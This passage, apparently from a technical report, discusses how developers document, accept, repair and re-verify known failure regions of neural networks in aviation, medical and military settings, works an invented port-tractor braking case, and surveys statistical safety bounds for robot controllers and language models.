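A reviewer is most likely to challenge the justification, because the simulations cover only a sample of the possible paths and 40 feet is a thin margin. The supplier could strengthen the case by computing an over-approximation of all the paths from the region and proving that none comes within 500 feet. The reviewer would also want to know whether the recorded traffic resembles the traffic where the drone will fly.

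### Where networks fit the form badly

The entry for the technical cause contains the word "probably", which would be unusual for ordinary software, where a programmer can usually point to the faulty line. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret a network's weights, which makes it hard to trace a requirement to the part of the network that implements it. The supplier can test the explanation by adding training points near the boundary and retraining a copy of the network. If the failure region disappears, the explanation becomes more plausible, although retraining changes so much that the region might have disappeared anyway.

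One reason to look for the cause of a failure is that the same mistake may produce others. A complete failure map shows those other failures directly for the properties it covers, even if nobody can explain them. An applicant could argue that the map partly makes up for the missing explanation, but the map can't show which failures the next version of the network will have.

The Particle World networks had about 60,000 unsafe boxes each, and no authority could review a separate OPR for each one. The count is also a poor measure of a network's quality, because it depends on how finely the tool splits the domain. A developer can write one OPR for a group of regions with the same cause, severity and mitigation, and attach the list of boxes. Each OPR has a single class, so putting one significant region in a group of functional ones makes the whole group significant.

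The developer also has to add up the exposure of all the regions. If 1,000 regions each have an exposure of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, each looks negligible alone, but their total is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Splitting a failure into many reports could therefore hide its total risk.

Many of the remedies for a network's failures are also outside the supplier's control. The supplier may find the failure region, while the drone manufacturer builds the fallback and the operator enforces the speed limit. If the manufacturer later replaces the fallback, the supplier's justification for accepting the failure may no longer hold. The supplier and manufacturer therefore need to record which OPRs depend on which mitigation.

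When a company can't resolve a problem, the FAA and EASA ask it to pass the problem on in a form that the affected parties can understand. A list of five-dimensional boxes doesn't meet that standard, so the supplier has to describe in words the situations the boxes cover, as in the "Conditions" field above. Companies also need a way to share reports that may affect their other products. For a network trained on a faulty table, this means warning everyone working on other networks trained on that table.

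### Severity classes and probability targets

The terms "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic" come from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. For large aeroplanes, the FAA's guidance is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), known as AC 25.1309-1B, and EASA has a closely matching version. Drones have their own rules, but their developers often borrow these classes. The last column in the table uses the 3/*N* rule to give the number of independent, failure-free flight hours needed to demonstrate each target with 95% confidence.

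| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³, as a guide | 3,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
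| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

A single failure, however unlikely, must also never cause a catastrophic condition. In the fictional OPR, 400,000 hours of traffic data without an entry limit the exposure to at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which meets the target for a major condition. If the same failure were hazardous, the supplier would need 75 times as much data.

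Engineers disagree about whether failure-rate targets make sense for software. A hydraulic pump wears out at a rate its maker can measure, but a design error in software is there from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the severity of a possible failure determines how rigorous the development process has to be, but applicants can't infer a failure rate from that rigour. The safety assessment assigns no failure probability to the finished software.

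Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, defend using probabilities to describe software failures. Nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive, so failures look random from outside even though the program is deterministic. But they argue that testing can't demonstrate failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to accumulate 3 billion failure-free hours.

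Part of this dispute doesn't apply to a known failure region, because the network is certain to fail there. The only uncertainty is how often the aircraft meets those conditions. Safety assessments already use probabilities for outside conditions such as strong crosswinds, and an applicant could present the probability of meeting a region's conditions in the same way. The estimate would still depend on the assumed traffic, which Intel and IBM disagreed about. It would also exclude any failures the map missed.

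### Medical devices and military systems

Medical regulators also accept devices with known software defects. In *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers for a list of unresolved anomalies. For each one, it asks how the anomaly was found, its root cause "where possible", its effect on safety and effectiveness, including any effect on how people use the device, and a risk-based reason for not fixing it. The qualifier "where possible" suits neural networks better than aviation's request for the underlying technical cause.

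The reason usually draws on ISO 14971 (2019), the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The manufacturer decides in advance which risks are acceptable, then reduces risks through safer design, protective measures and warnings, in that order of preference. If a remaining risk is too high and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may accept it only if the medical benefits outweigh it. The guidance on OPRs has no comparable provision, so an airline can't justify a significant defect by citing the fuel the system saves.

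When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, ISO 14971 has the manufacturer list the possible consequences and use those to judge the risk. The related software standard, IEC 62304, requires manufacturers to decide how rigorously to develop software on the assumption that it will fail.

The US Department of Defense is more specific about who may accept a risk. Under its standard MIL-STD-882E (2012), engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and a matrix converts the two ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk. Under the Department's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, and high ones to the service's most senior acquisition official. The responsible official must accept the risk before people are exposed to it, and a representative of the users must formally agree to any high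 or serious risk.

Unlike the military rule, Intel's first replacement policy let the manufacturer decide which customers' errors mattered. A company that releases a network with known failures could voluntarily adopt the military rule, so that the engineer who trained the network could not accept its worst failures alone.

MIL-STD-882E treats software separately because past data poorly predict how likely a software function is to fail. Engineers combine the severity of a possible failure with how much control the software has, and the result determines how much analysis and testing they must do. If they don't do the required work, the most critical software counts as a high risk. Like EASA's example of the unverified requirement, this rule prevents a developer from treating missing evidence as evidence of safety.

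### Defects that surface once in 5,000 years

Authorities tolerate known defects partly because repairs carry their own risks. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, Adams (1984) studied how often individual defects caused failures in nine IBM software products. About a third of the defects would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. The table shows the distribution for one product. The last column comes from dividing each share of the defects by the corresponding time between failures.

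| Average time between failures caused by one defect | Share of defects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years or less | 1.9% | 66% |
| 16 to 50 years | 7.1% | 22% |
| 160 to 500 years | 28.1% | 10% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |

Repairing all the defects in the last row would prevent fewer than one failure in a hundred. Adams therefore advised most customers not to install fixes for defects they had not encountered, except for the few that caused trouble for many users.

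Later evidence shows that fixes are often incorrect. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes made to four large operating systems after release. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. Of the incorrect fixes, 43% led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. The figures include fixes that only partly solved the original problem, so the share that introduced a new fault is lower.

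Even a much lower rate can make a repair counterproductive. In the product above, an average defect caused a failure about once in 96 years. Repairing a 5,000-year defect removes 1/5,000 of a failure per year. If a fraction *q* of repairs introduces a new defect of average frequency, each repair adds *q*/96 failures per year. The repair reduces the number of failures only if

q < 96/5,000 ≈ 1.9%.

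A developer who introduces a new defect in one repair out of 50 would therefore do better to leave a typical rare defect alone. The calculation assumes that all failures are equally harmful and that new defects resemble the old ones. Testing may catch the most frequent new defects before release, which would make repairs more worthwhile.

A failure that can kill people may be unacceptable even if it is rare. A failure that occurs once in 5,000 years of use has a rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate meets the target for a hazardous condition but is 23 times too high for a catastrophic one. Failures also become more frequent as the number of users grows. If 10,000 drones were in continuous use, one of them would meet such a defect every six months on average.

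The main reason for leaving a rare fault alone no longer applies when someone may trigger it deliberately. The 5,000-year average applies to ordinary use, but someone who knows the failing input can produce it on the first attempt. Publishing the failure conditions in an OPR could help an attacker, but the aircraft manufacturer and operators need this information to protect themselves. Developers should share the details with those who need them and repair or block any severe failure that an attacker can trigger.

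The risk of a faulty fix also depends on the kind of repair. It is a strong reason not to retrain a good network to remove one harmless region, but a weaker reason to avoid abstention or a local patch that a verifier has checked. Abstention adds a check and a fallback, which can have faults too. For a severe failure with low exposure, a developer should therefore consider a verified patch or abstention before accepting the failure.

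### Rules for learned components in late 2026

No aviation standard written specifically for learned components is yet in force. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been preparing one since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Slides from August 2025 gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

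The first edition will cover only components at assurance levels C and D, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The level generally reflects how severe a component's failure could be: catastrophic for A, hazardous for B, major for C and minor for D. The committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA likewise plans at first to accept only applications that have no learned components at levels A and B, and only learned components trained offline on labelled examples.

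EASA has proposed general AI rules that are meant to implement the EU's AI Act in aviation. The comment period closed in March, but as of September the agency had not yet published its responses or its second proposal, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the amended Act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

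The FAA is working through individual projects instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one in which Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network complies with the existing rules. The network is at level D and the pilot makes the decision, so the project offers little guidance on accepting a serious failure. AC 20-189 wouldn't apply to a system whose worst effect is minor.

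None of these efforts has produced a separate procedure for known failure regions. AC 20-189 and AMC 20-189 cover all airborne electronic systems above the severity threshold and make no exception for learned software, so a known failure in a network would go through the ordinary OPR process. The draft standard leaves the existing software and hardware standards unchanged. Under its first edition, the two sets of guidance would overlap mainly at level C, where a failure can be at most major.

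EASA's guidance on learning deals with known deficiencies only indirectly. It defines learning assurance as the work of showing that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", which suggests repair more than acceptance. Where developers can't fully explain a model's internal logic, the agency expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. EASA also states that the use of AI can't lower safety expectations, so a justification too weak for ordinary software would also be too weak for a network.

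The FAA's terminology could cause confusion. In meetings with industry, it has used "intended behavior" for a model's output on inputs inside its operational design domain and "unintended behavior" for its output on inputs outside it. By this definition, a wrong output in a failure region inside the domain is still "intended", although it breaks a requirement. If the developer excludes the region from the domain, the same output becomes "unintended". An open problem report (OPR) should therefore state which requirement the network violates and whether the region lies inside the approved domain.

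## One case worked from map to release

This case and its figures are invented. A driverless tractor moves containers around a port. A small ReLU network sets the brakes ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, using five inputs: the distance to whatever is ahead, the closing speed, the tractor's speed, its load and the slope of the road. Other traffic stays far enough behind that nobody would hit the tractor if it braked fully. The safety assessment allows the network to cause at most 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour.

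The verifier has proved 97% of the input domain safe, which leaves three regions:

- In region A, the tractor is fast and heavily loaded, and the network brakes too gently to avoid a collision.
- In region B, the network brakes although the vehicle ahead is pulling away.
- Region C is undecided. The network switches from coasting to braking there, and the verifier's bounds are too loose to settle the matter.

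### From decisions to visits

| Region | Share of volume | Exposure per decision | Decisions per hour | Average visit | Visits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 10⁻⁹ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 decisions | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| B | 1.5% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 | 20 decisions | 0.36 |
| C | 1.3% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.036 | 10 decisions | 0.0036 |

Decisions are a tenth of a second apart, so multiplying each exposure by 36,000 gives the number of decisions per hour that fall in the region. A single encounter produces several of these decisions but at most one collision, so dividing by the average number of decisions per visit gives the number of separate encounters per hour.

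Even when we count visits, region A's rate is 72 times the budget if every visit ends in a collision. A visit would have to last 36 seconds to bring the rate within the budget, and a tractor heading for an obstacle would reach it sooner.

The estimate for A is also hard to confirm. By the 3/*N* rule, logs would have to cover about 417,000 hours without a visit. A fleet of 100 tractors working ten hours a day would need almost 14 months to log that many hours.

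### Choosing a response for each region

The deployment times in this table are rough estimates for a controller of this size.

| Response | Needs from the map | Guarantees | Can break | Running cost | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Failing inputs, ideally with correct outputs | Nothing until the verifier has checked the new network | Any behaviour | None | Weeks to months |
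| Patching | Complete regions and a safe output for each | Safe outputs in the listed regions | Border strips, or any output if the edit changes a whole layer | A few more parameters, for local patches | Days to weeks |
| Domain narrowing | An over-approximation in terms that people or equipment can observe | No failures in the excluded regions, if the limit holds | Nothing in the network | Lost use | Days |
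| Abstention | An over-approximation short enough to search at every decision | The network has no control in the listed regions | Safe operation, if the fallback acts late or needlessly | A region check at every decision | Weeks, if a fallback exists |
| Acceptance | An upper bound on the failing share, with exposure and severity | Nothing | Nothing | Monitoring | As long as the review takes |

The developer can't accept region A, because it exceeds the budget 72 times over. Retraining is a poor way to fix it, because the logs contain almost no examples from the region and changing every weight would void the proofs for 97% of the domain to correct 0.2%. A speed limiter would work, since region A contains only speeds above 8 metres per second. But the tractor normally drives at 10, so long runs would take 25% longer.

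Patching is a better candidate because full braking is the right output everywhere in A. When Kresse and colleagues allowed full braking as the only replacement action, their average repair time on the small cruise-control task fell from 29 to 5 seconds. Abstention also applies full braking, but it leaves the network unchanged. The developer proves that full braking prevents a collision from every state in A and chooses abstention. If the network changes later, the tractor will need a new list of regions rather than a new patch.

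**Region B.** Abstention would replace mild, needless braking with a full stop every 2.8 hours. Narrowing wouldn't work either, because the tractor can't control what the vehicle ahead does. Local patches might have to correct thousands of linear pieces, when the problem seems to have a single cause: the training data lacks departing vehicles. Retraining addresses that cause, and the fleet provides about 360 visits a day to learn from. Since the braking only delays the tractor, the developer accepts B in the first release, records it, and retrains for the second.

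**Region C.** The easiest remedy is more computing time. Suppose further splitting proves most of C safe and leaves a remainder with an exposure of 10⁻⁷. The tractor abstains in that remainder, which causes one full stop about every 2,800 hours.

To accept the original C instead, the developer would have to show that fewer than one visit in 36,000 ends in a collision. That would take about 108,000 simulated visits without a collision. Running that many simulations is feasible, but the result would use up the whole collision allowance and would be only as accurate as the simulator.

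Shrinking C also makes the run-time check easier to justify. If the check or the brakes fail on a fraction *q* of visits, the collision rate could be as high as

*q* × (visits to A + visits to C).

To meet the budget, *q* must stay below about one in 36,000 with the original C, or one in 3,700 with the smaller C. A is the region known to cause collisions, but C determines this requirement because the tractor visits the original C 500 times as often as A.

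### If the assumptions change

*Full braking is not a safe fallback.* On a public road, a vehicle behind might hit a tractor that stops suddenly. If one visit to region B in 3.6 million ended in such a collision, B alone would use up the budget, and the developer would have to retrain before the first release. In the remainder of C, no more than one full stop in about 3,600 could be allowed to cause a collision. In A, the fallback should brake only as hard as needed to miss the obstacle. If full braking can't avoid the obstacle from some states in A, those states belong to the losing set, and either the fallback must take over earlier or the tractor must drive more slowly.

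*An adversary can choose the inputs.* Someone driving another vehicle could deliberately create the conditions of any region, so the exposure figures no longer help. Abstention in A and C still works if the check and the fallback are reliable, though the attacker can now force the tractor to stop. The developer can no longer argue that a rare failure of the check is tolerable, and may need a second, independent check. An attacker who can alter the sensor readings could also hide that the tractor is in a listed region, and a better map would not prevent that.

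If the fix takes six months, the fleet would work about 182,000 hours in that time and visit region A 1.3 times on average. The budget for that period allows 0.018 collisions. If the region check takes that long to install, the developer has to fit the speed limiter first. The developer also has to clear region C by further proofs or simulation, because the limiter doesn't exclude it and the fleet would visit it about 655 times.

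The response to the Boeing 737 display fault followed this order, with a quick interim prohibition and a later software update. Boeing first issued instructions for installing the corrected software in April 2020, four months after the prohibition. The FAA made the update mandatory only from October 2024 and allowed another 12 months to install it, so the prohibition could remain in some manuals for almost six years. An interim limit should have an end date and someone responsible for meeting it.

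### What the change affects

Aviation developers plan a modification with a *change-impact analysis*. According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), it determines how far a change extends, what its impact is, and what the developer has to verify again. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) offers a non-binding checklist. The analysis identifies the released version the change builds on and the problem reports it is meant to correct, then covers changes to the requirements, code, tools, hardware, interfaces and configuration data.

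It also has to cover parts that the developer doesn't modify but the change affects. The trade association of the US aerospace industry calls these "affected areas" (AIA, 2022). The tractor's first release adds a list of regions, a check and a switch. The affected areas include the processor, which has to search the list ten times a second, and the brakes, which will have to bring the tractor to a full stop more often. They also include the network, although its weights stay the same, because it takes over after each stop in states it may rarely have encountered. The developer therefore simulates the whole tractor again, including the handovers.

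The second release contains a retrained network, so the developer has to verify the whole domain again.

### Which proofs remain valid

A proof remains valid as long as nothing it depends on has changed. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), a paper on AI hardware design, proves this rule for chains of lemmas, if the dependency record is complete and the tool rechecks everything affected. In one five-step design, reusing proofs cut the number of solver queries from 92 to 27.

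A proof about a network depends on its weights, the property, the set of inputs and the arithmetic. What the developer can keep therefore depends on the response:

- After abstention, narrowing or acceptance, every label on the map still holds, because the network is the same.
- After a local patch, a label still holds if its box lies wholly outside the patched pieces and their border strips.
- After retraining, no label holds until the verifier has checked it on the new network.

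Region C consists of boxes on which the verifier ran out of time, but its partial results can still be useful. For example, it may have found that no input in a box gives an unsafe output if neuron 4 is on and neuron 9 is off. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, call such a combination a conflict. They prove that it remains a conflict for the same network on any part of the box, so the verifier can skip it after splitting the box. This doesn't hold for larger sets of inputs, so if the developer widens a box to allow for sensor errors, the verifier has to start again.

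Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 491 queries about safety certificates for a spacecraft docking task. The verifier tried each query for 5 seconds, split the box if it ran out of time, and gave each new part 1.5 times as long. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. In a second test, which measured how much an image can change before a classifier's answer changes, the speedup was only 1.35-fold.

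The old proofs can only guide the verification of the retrained network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that records how the verifier split the original problem into cases. IVAN starts the new verification from those cases and drops splits that helped little. In a small example, verification from scratch took nine bound calculations, starting from the old cases took five, and IVAN took three.

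Every calculation uses the new weights, so the result is a full proof for the new network. The average speedup was 2.4-fold on image classifiers and 3.8-fold on ACAS Xu. IVAN relies on the old and new networks behaving alike, and many of the updates it targets are slight, such as rounding the weights. Retraining that removes region B may change the network more, so the developer should then expect a smaller speedup.

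Another method stores *templates*. A template is a box of values at an intermediate layer that the verifier has already proved to give safe outputs. If the values for a new query fit inside it, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speedup, which simplifies to

S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

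Here L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the templates, ρ is the share of queries that fit a template, and c is the time spent making and checking templates as a share of the normal verification time. With seven layers, templates at layer 2 and c = 0.1, verification is 1.23 times as fast if 40% of the queries fit. If only 10% fit, it is 3% slower.

Few queries fit a template when each leaves different ReLUs uncertain, because a template broad enough for all of them has bounds too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues' tool uses a small sample to estimate what share of queries will fit, and skips templates if they are unlikely to help. A template's proof depends only on the layers after the template, so the proof would also hold after a repair that changes only earlier layers.

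### Agreeing on retraining in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some retraining before it happens. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer submits a plan for later changes with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

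The FDA's December 2024 edition gives an example that resembles region B. A patient monitor raises too many false alarms, and its maker plans to retrain it to raise fewer while keeping its sensitivity to real emergencies within a stated margin of the original. If the retrained model meets both criteria, the maker may release it. If it also predicts emergencies before they begin, the maker needs a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan did not cover it. In another example, the maker of ventilator software has to use a different standard for the correct answers than its plan specified, so it also needs a new application.

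Neither the FDA's guidance nor the FAA's applies to a port tractor, but the developer can write a similar plan before retraining:

| Part of the plan | Entry for region B |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New weights in the same network structure, trained on logged visits to B |
| Required improvement | No more than 0.05 visits with needless braking per hour, down from 0.36 |
| Required proofs | At least 97% of the domain proved safe, and full braking proved safe in every remaining region that could cause a collision |
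| Comparison | Both the first release and the latest one |
| If a criterion is not met | Record the failure and keep the current version |

Writing the criteria first makes it harder to relax them once the results are in. The FDA asks for the comparison with both versions because comparing only with the previous one can miss changes that build up over several releases. If each release could lengthen the average journey by 2% compared with the last, ten releases could lengthen it by almost 22%.

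The developer looks for regressions by running both networks on 10,000 hours of logs not used in training and examining every disagreement outside region B. The developer can expect about 3,600 visits to B in these logs, which is plenty to measure the improvement, but less than one decision in A, so only the verifier can show whether the new network is safe there. Suppose the verifier reports that region B is gone but A has grown from 0.2% to 0.3% of the domain. The release can still meet the plan if the tractor receives the new list and full braking is safe throughout the enlarged region.

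### Loading the verified version

The tractor has to run the same network that the verifier checked. The FAA asks developers of software that operators load onto aircraft to protect it against corruption and partial loading, and to provide a way to check its part number after loading. A part number shows which version someone meant to load, while a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file, also reveals a change to a single weight.

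The developer computes the hash from the file that the verifier reads, and the tractor checks its network file against that hash at every start. If a tool rounds or converts the weights for the tractor's processor, the verifier should analyse the converted file. The list of regions needs its own hash and a record of the network it belongs to, because an old list used with a new network would send the tractor to its fallback in the wrong places.

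The same applies when a developer returns to an earlier version. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider criteria for undoing an update. A developer who restores the old network also has to restore the old list.

### When to draw a new map

The tractor records every visit to a listed region, with the inputs, the action taken and any output it withheld. A withheld output that violates the property in region C is a counterexample, so the developer can relabel that part of C as failing. If the output meets the property, the label doesn't change.

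With 1,000 fleet hours a day, the developer expects one visit to A about every 139 days. If the visits are independent, the chance of two within 30 days is only 2%, so two would be a good reason to investigate. The developer expects 2.5 visits a week to the rest of C, and nine or more would occur by chance in about one week in 800.

If a region gets more visits than expected, the developer updates the exposures and reconsiders the choice of response. For instance, if B turns out to be twice as common as expected, the port may want the retrained version sooner. The extra visits alone don't require a new map, because the labels describe the network, which has not changed.

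A new map is necessary when:

- the weights or the arithmetic change;
- new sensors or scaling change what the inputs mean;
- the developer changes the property or permits a wider range of inputs;
- someone finds an error in the verifier that could have affected the proofs.

New brakes or a higher maximum load leave the network's outputs unchanged, but they may change which outputs are safe. The developer then has to revise the property before recomputing the map, and prove again that full braking is a safe fallback.

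If the log shows a violation in a region that the map labels as proved safe, the proof, the property file or the installed software is wrong. Until the developer knows which, none of the "safe" labels is reliable, and the tractors should run without the network.

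## Large models, for which no complete map exists

The tractor's network has five inputs and a requirement that engineers can write as a formula. Image classifiers, language models and vision-language-action models (which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements) have far more inputs and rarely have a complete formal requirement. Their developers usually work from a list of failures that testers happened to find.

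### What blocks the map

A verifier needs much more memory than the network it checks. The competition winner α,β-CROWN encloses uncertain ReLUs between straight lines and stores an adjustable slope for each neuron in each case it examines. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, found that for a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 GB, a thousand times as much. Splitting the weights between two graphics processors cut peak memory by 34% to 39% for wide networks, but it saved no memory once the verifier began dividing the problem into cases, because the slopes then took up most of the memory.

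Their tests included a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 75,000 parameters. The two vision transformers that Ladner and colleagues included in the 2026 competition were about the same size, and α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the queries about them undecided. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model anyone can download, has nearly a million times as many parameters.

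The number of inputs is a separate obstacle. The competition's largest network, which the tools checked only for small changes to single images, has 150,528 inputs. Halving each input's range once would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes, a number with more than 45,000 digits. Text is no easier, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10¹⁶⁰ possible prompts of 32 tokens.

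A verifier needs a precise definition of the property to check, which even unlimited computing power would not supply. Engineers can forbid a robot to drive forward when an obstacle is 20 cm ahead, but nobody has a formula for "pedestrian" or "harmful advice". Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no program can decide in general whether a piece of code is secure. Testers therefore use a program that labels each output, such as a toxicity classifier, and any guarantee is relative to its labels. Such tests are scarce for robots, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks have not kept pace with the models' capabilities.

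### Verifying only the network that chooses the action

FEARL, a robot design from June 2026, avoids verifying the large model. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* describes how it divides the work:

1. A foundation model, trained in advance on broad data, processes the camera image and the instruction. It outputs a short list of numbers, the context vector.
2. A squashing function keeps each of these numbers between −1 and 1.
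3. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons receives the context vector and the readings of safety sensors, such as laser distances. It chooses the action.

Each property forbids certain actions for a range of sensor readings, whatever the context vector contains, so those actions stay forbidden even when the foundation model makes a mistake. Because the context is bounded, the small network's inputs lie in a finite box, which an extended version of ε-ProVe can map. The labels are statistical, with a target of at most 0.5% violations in the certified region. Outside that region, a shield checks every action, as in verification-guided shielding.

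Let *C* be the certified share of the domain, *U* the remaining share and ρ the permitted share of violations within *C*. Let *D* be the highest density of the inputs the robot meets. Multiplying density by volume gives three bounds:

violations per decision ≤ ρ · D · C

share of decisions in the uncertified region ≤ D · U

reward lost per run ≤ T · D · U · R_max

Here *T* is the number of decisions in a run and R_max is the highest possible reward. The first bound holds with the same confidence as the map.

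For an indoor robot that used SmolVLA, a ready-made vision-language-action model, *C* was 91.2%, *T* was 500 and R_max was about 1. *D* is at least 1, its value when inputs are evenly spread. Even at *D* = 1, the bounds allow violations on up to 0.46% of decisions, shield checks on up to 8.8% and a lost reward of up to 44. Rewards in this task range only from about −5 to 1, so the bound on lost reward rules nothing out. *D* is probably much higher, because a model's context vectors cluster. Another version of the robot uses three of the context numbers to mark which target to approach. If these numbers take only a few exact values, *D* is infinite and all three bounds are useless.

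The measured results are more informative:

| Task | Domain certified | Success, no shield | Success, shield | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.13% |
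| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.74% |

The shield replaced about one in 90 of the SmolVLA robot's actions, yet the robot's success rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. A replacement action is safe but may not lead towards the goal. The custom controller had more than twice as much uncertified volume, but its success rate fell by less than two points, so certified volume is a poor guide to how much shielding will reduce success.

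The team also ran a version of the indoor controller on a physical robot without retraining it. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. The success rate was 61.1% either way. With only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. The map behind this test was also weaker, because the tool used only 100 samples at a time. By the formula 1 − Rⁿ, 100 safe samples give only 39% confidence that at least 99.5% of a single box is safe, although the paper gives 97.6%.

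The guarantee also depends on what the sensors detect. The indoor robot uses 11 laser distances, 18 degrees apart. The property that forbids driving into an obstacle straight ahead applies when the three central distances are all 20 cm or less. At that range, neighbouring rays are about 6 cm apart, so only one ray, or none, may hit a thin table leg. If the scanner gets no valid reading for a ray, the software enters the maximum distance, 3 metres, as though the way were clear. Entering zero would be more cautious but would cause needless stops. FEARL can't cover hazards that the safety sensors don't measure, such as a glass standing too close to the edge of a table.

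### Statistical certificates for language models

A language model samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Developers therefore need to know how probable a harmful answer is.

The simplest method is to sample, as for the boxes on a map. If none of 1,000 sampled responses to a prompt is harmful, the probability of harm is at most 0.46% with 99% confidence. That bound may not hold at another temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to one prompt and found none harmful at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0.

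They also calculate a lower bound that doesn't depend on chance. The model supplies the probability of every token, and multiplying these gives the exact probability of a whole response. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses found so far gives a minimum for the total probability of a harmful response, however the search found them.

BEAVER, a tool by Wadhwa and colleagues, computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a prompt is acceptable. It explores the most probable continuations first and tracks the total probability of acceptable responses, violations and unexplored responses. If these totals are 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, the chance of an acceptable response lies between 0.60 and 0.85. This is a failure map of the responses to one prompt, with the unexplored responses as its undecided region.

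Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable response is below 90%, and safe otherwise. They tested five models on 300 prompts per task, combining ordinary test requests with adversarial instructions.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
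| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

These responses had at most 32 tokens, and longer ones quickly become too numerous to explore. The definition of "safe" is also lenient, since a safe prompt may still produce a violation one time in ten.

Because the 300 prompts are a random sample, they also show with 95% confidence that at least 14% of the toxicity prompts in the distribution they came from are risky for Qwen3-4B. This figure counts undecided prompts as harmless, which is cautious when the goal is to show that a model is dangerous. A developer deciding whether to release the model should count them as risky. The tool failed to prove 158 of the 300 prompts safe, so the upper limit is about 58%.

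An example requirement in *Lumos* (2025) is that responses to prompts drawn from a distribution meant to elicit harm are safe with probability at least 0.99. A developer could support this at 95% confidence by testing 299 independently drawn prompts and finding no failures. If the program that judges the responses misses a fifth of the harmful ones, the same result supports a probability of only 0.9875. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers certificates that account for imperfect judges. However, biases in the human labels used for calibration carry over to the certificates, and the paper warns against relying on them too heavily in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

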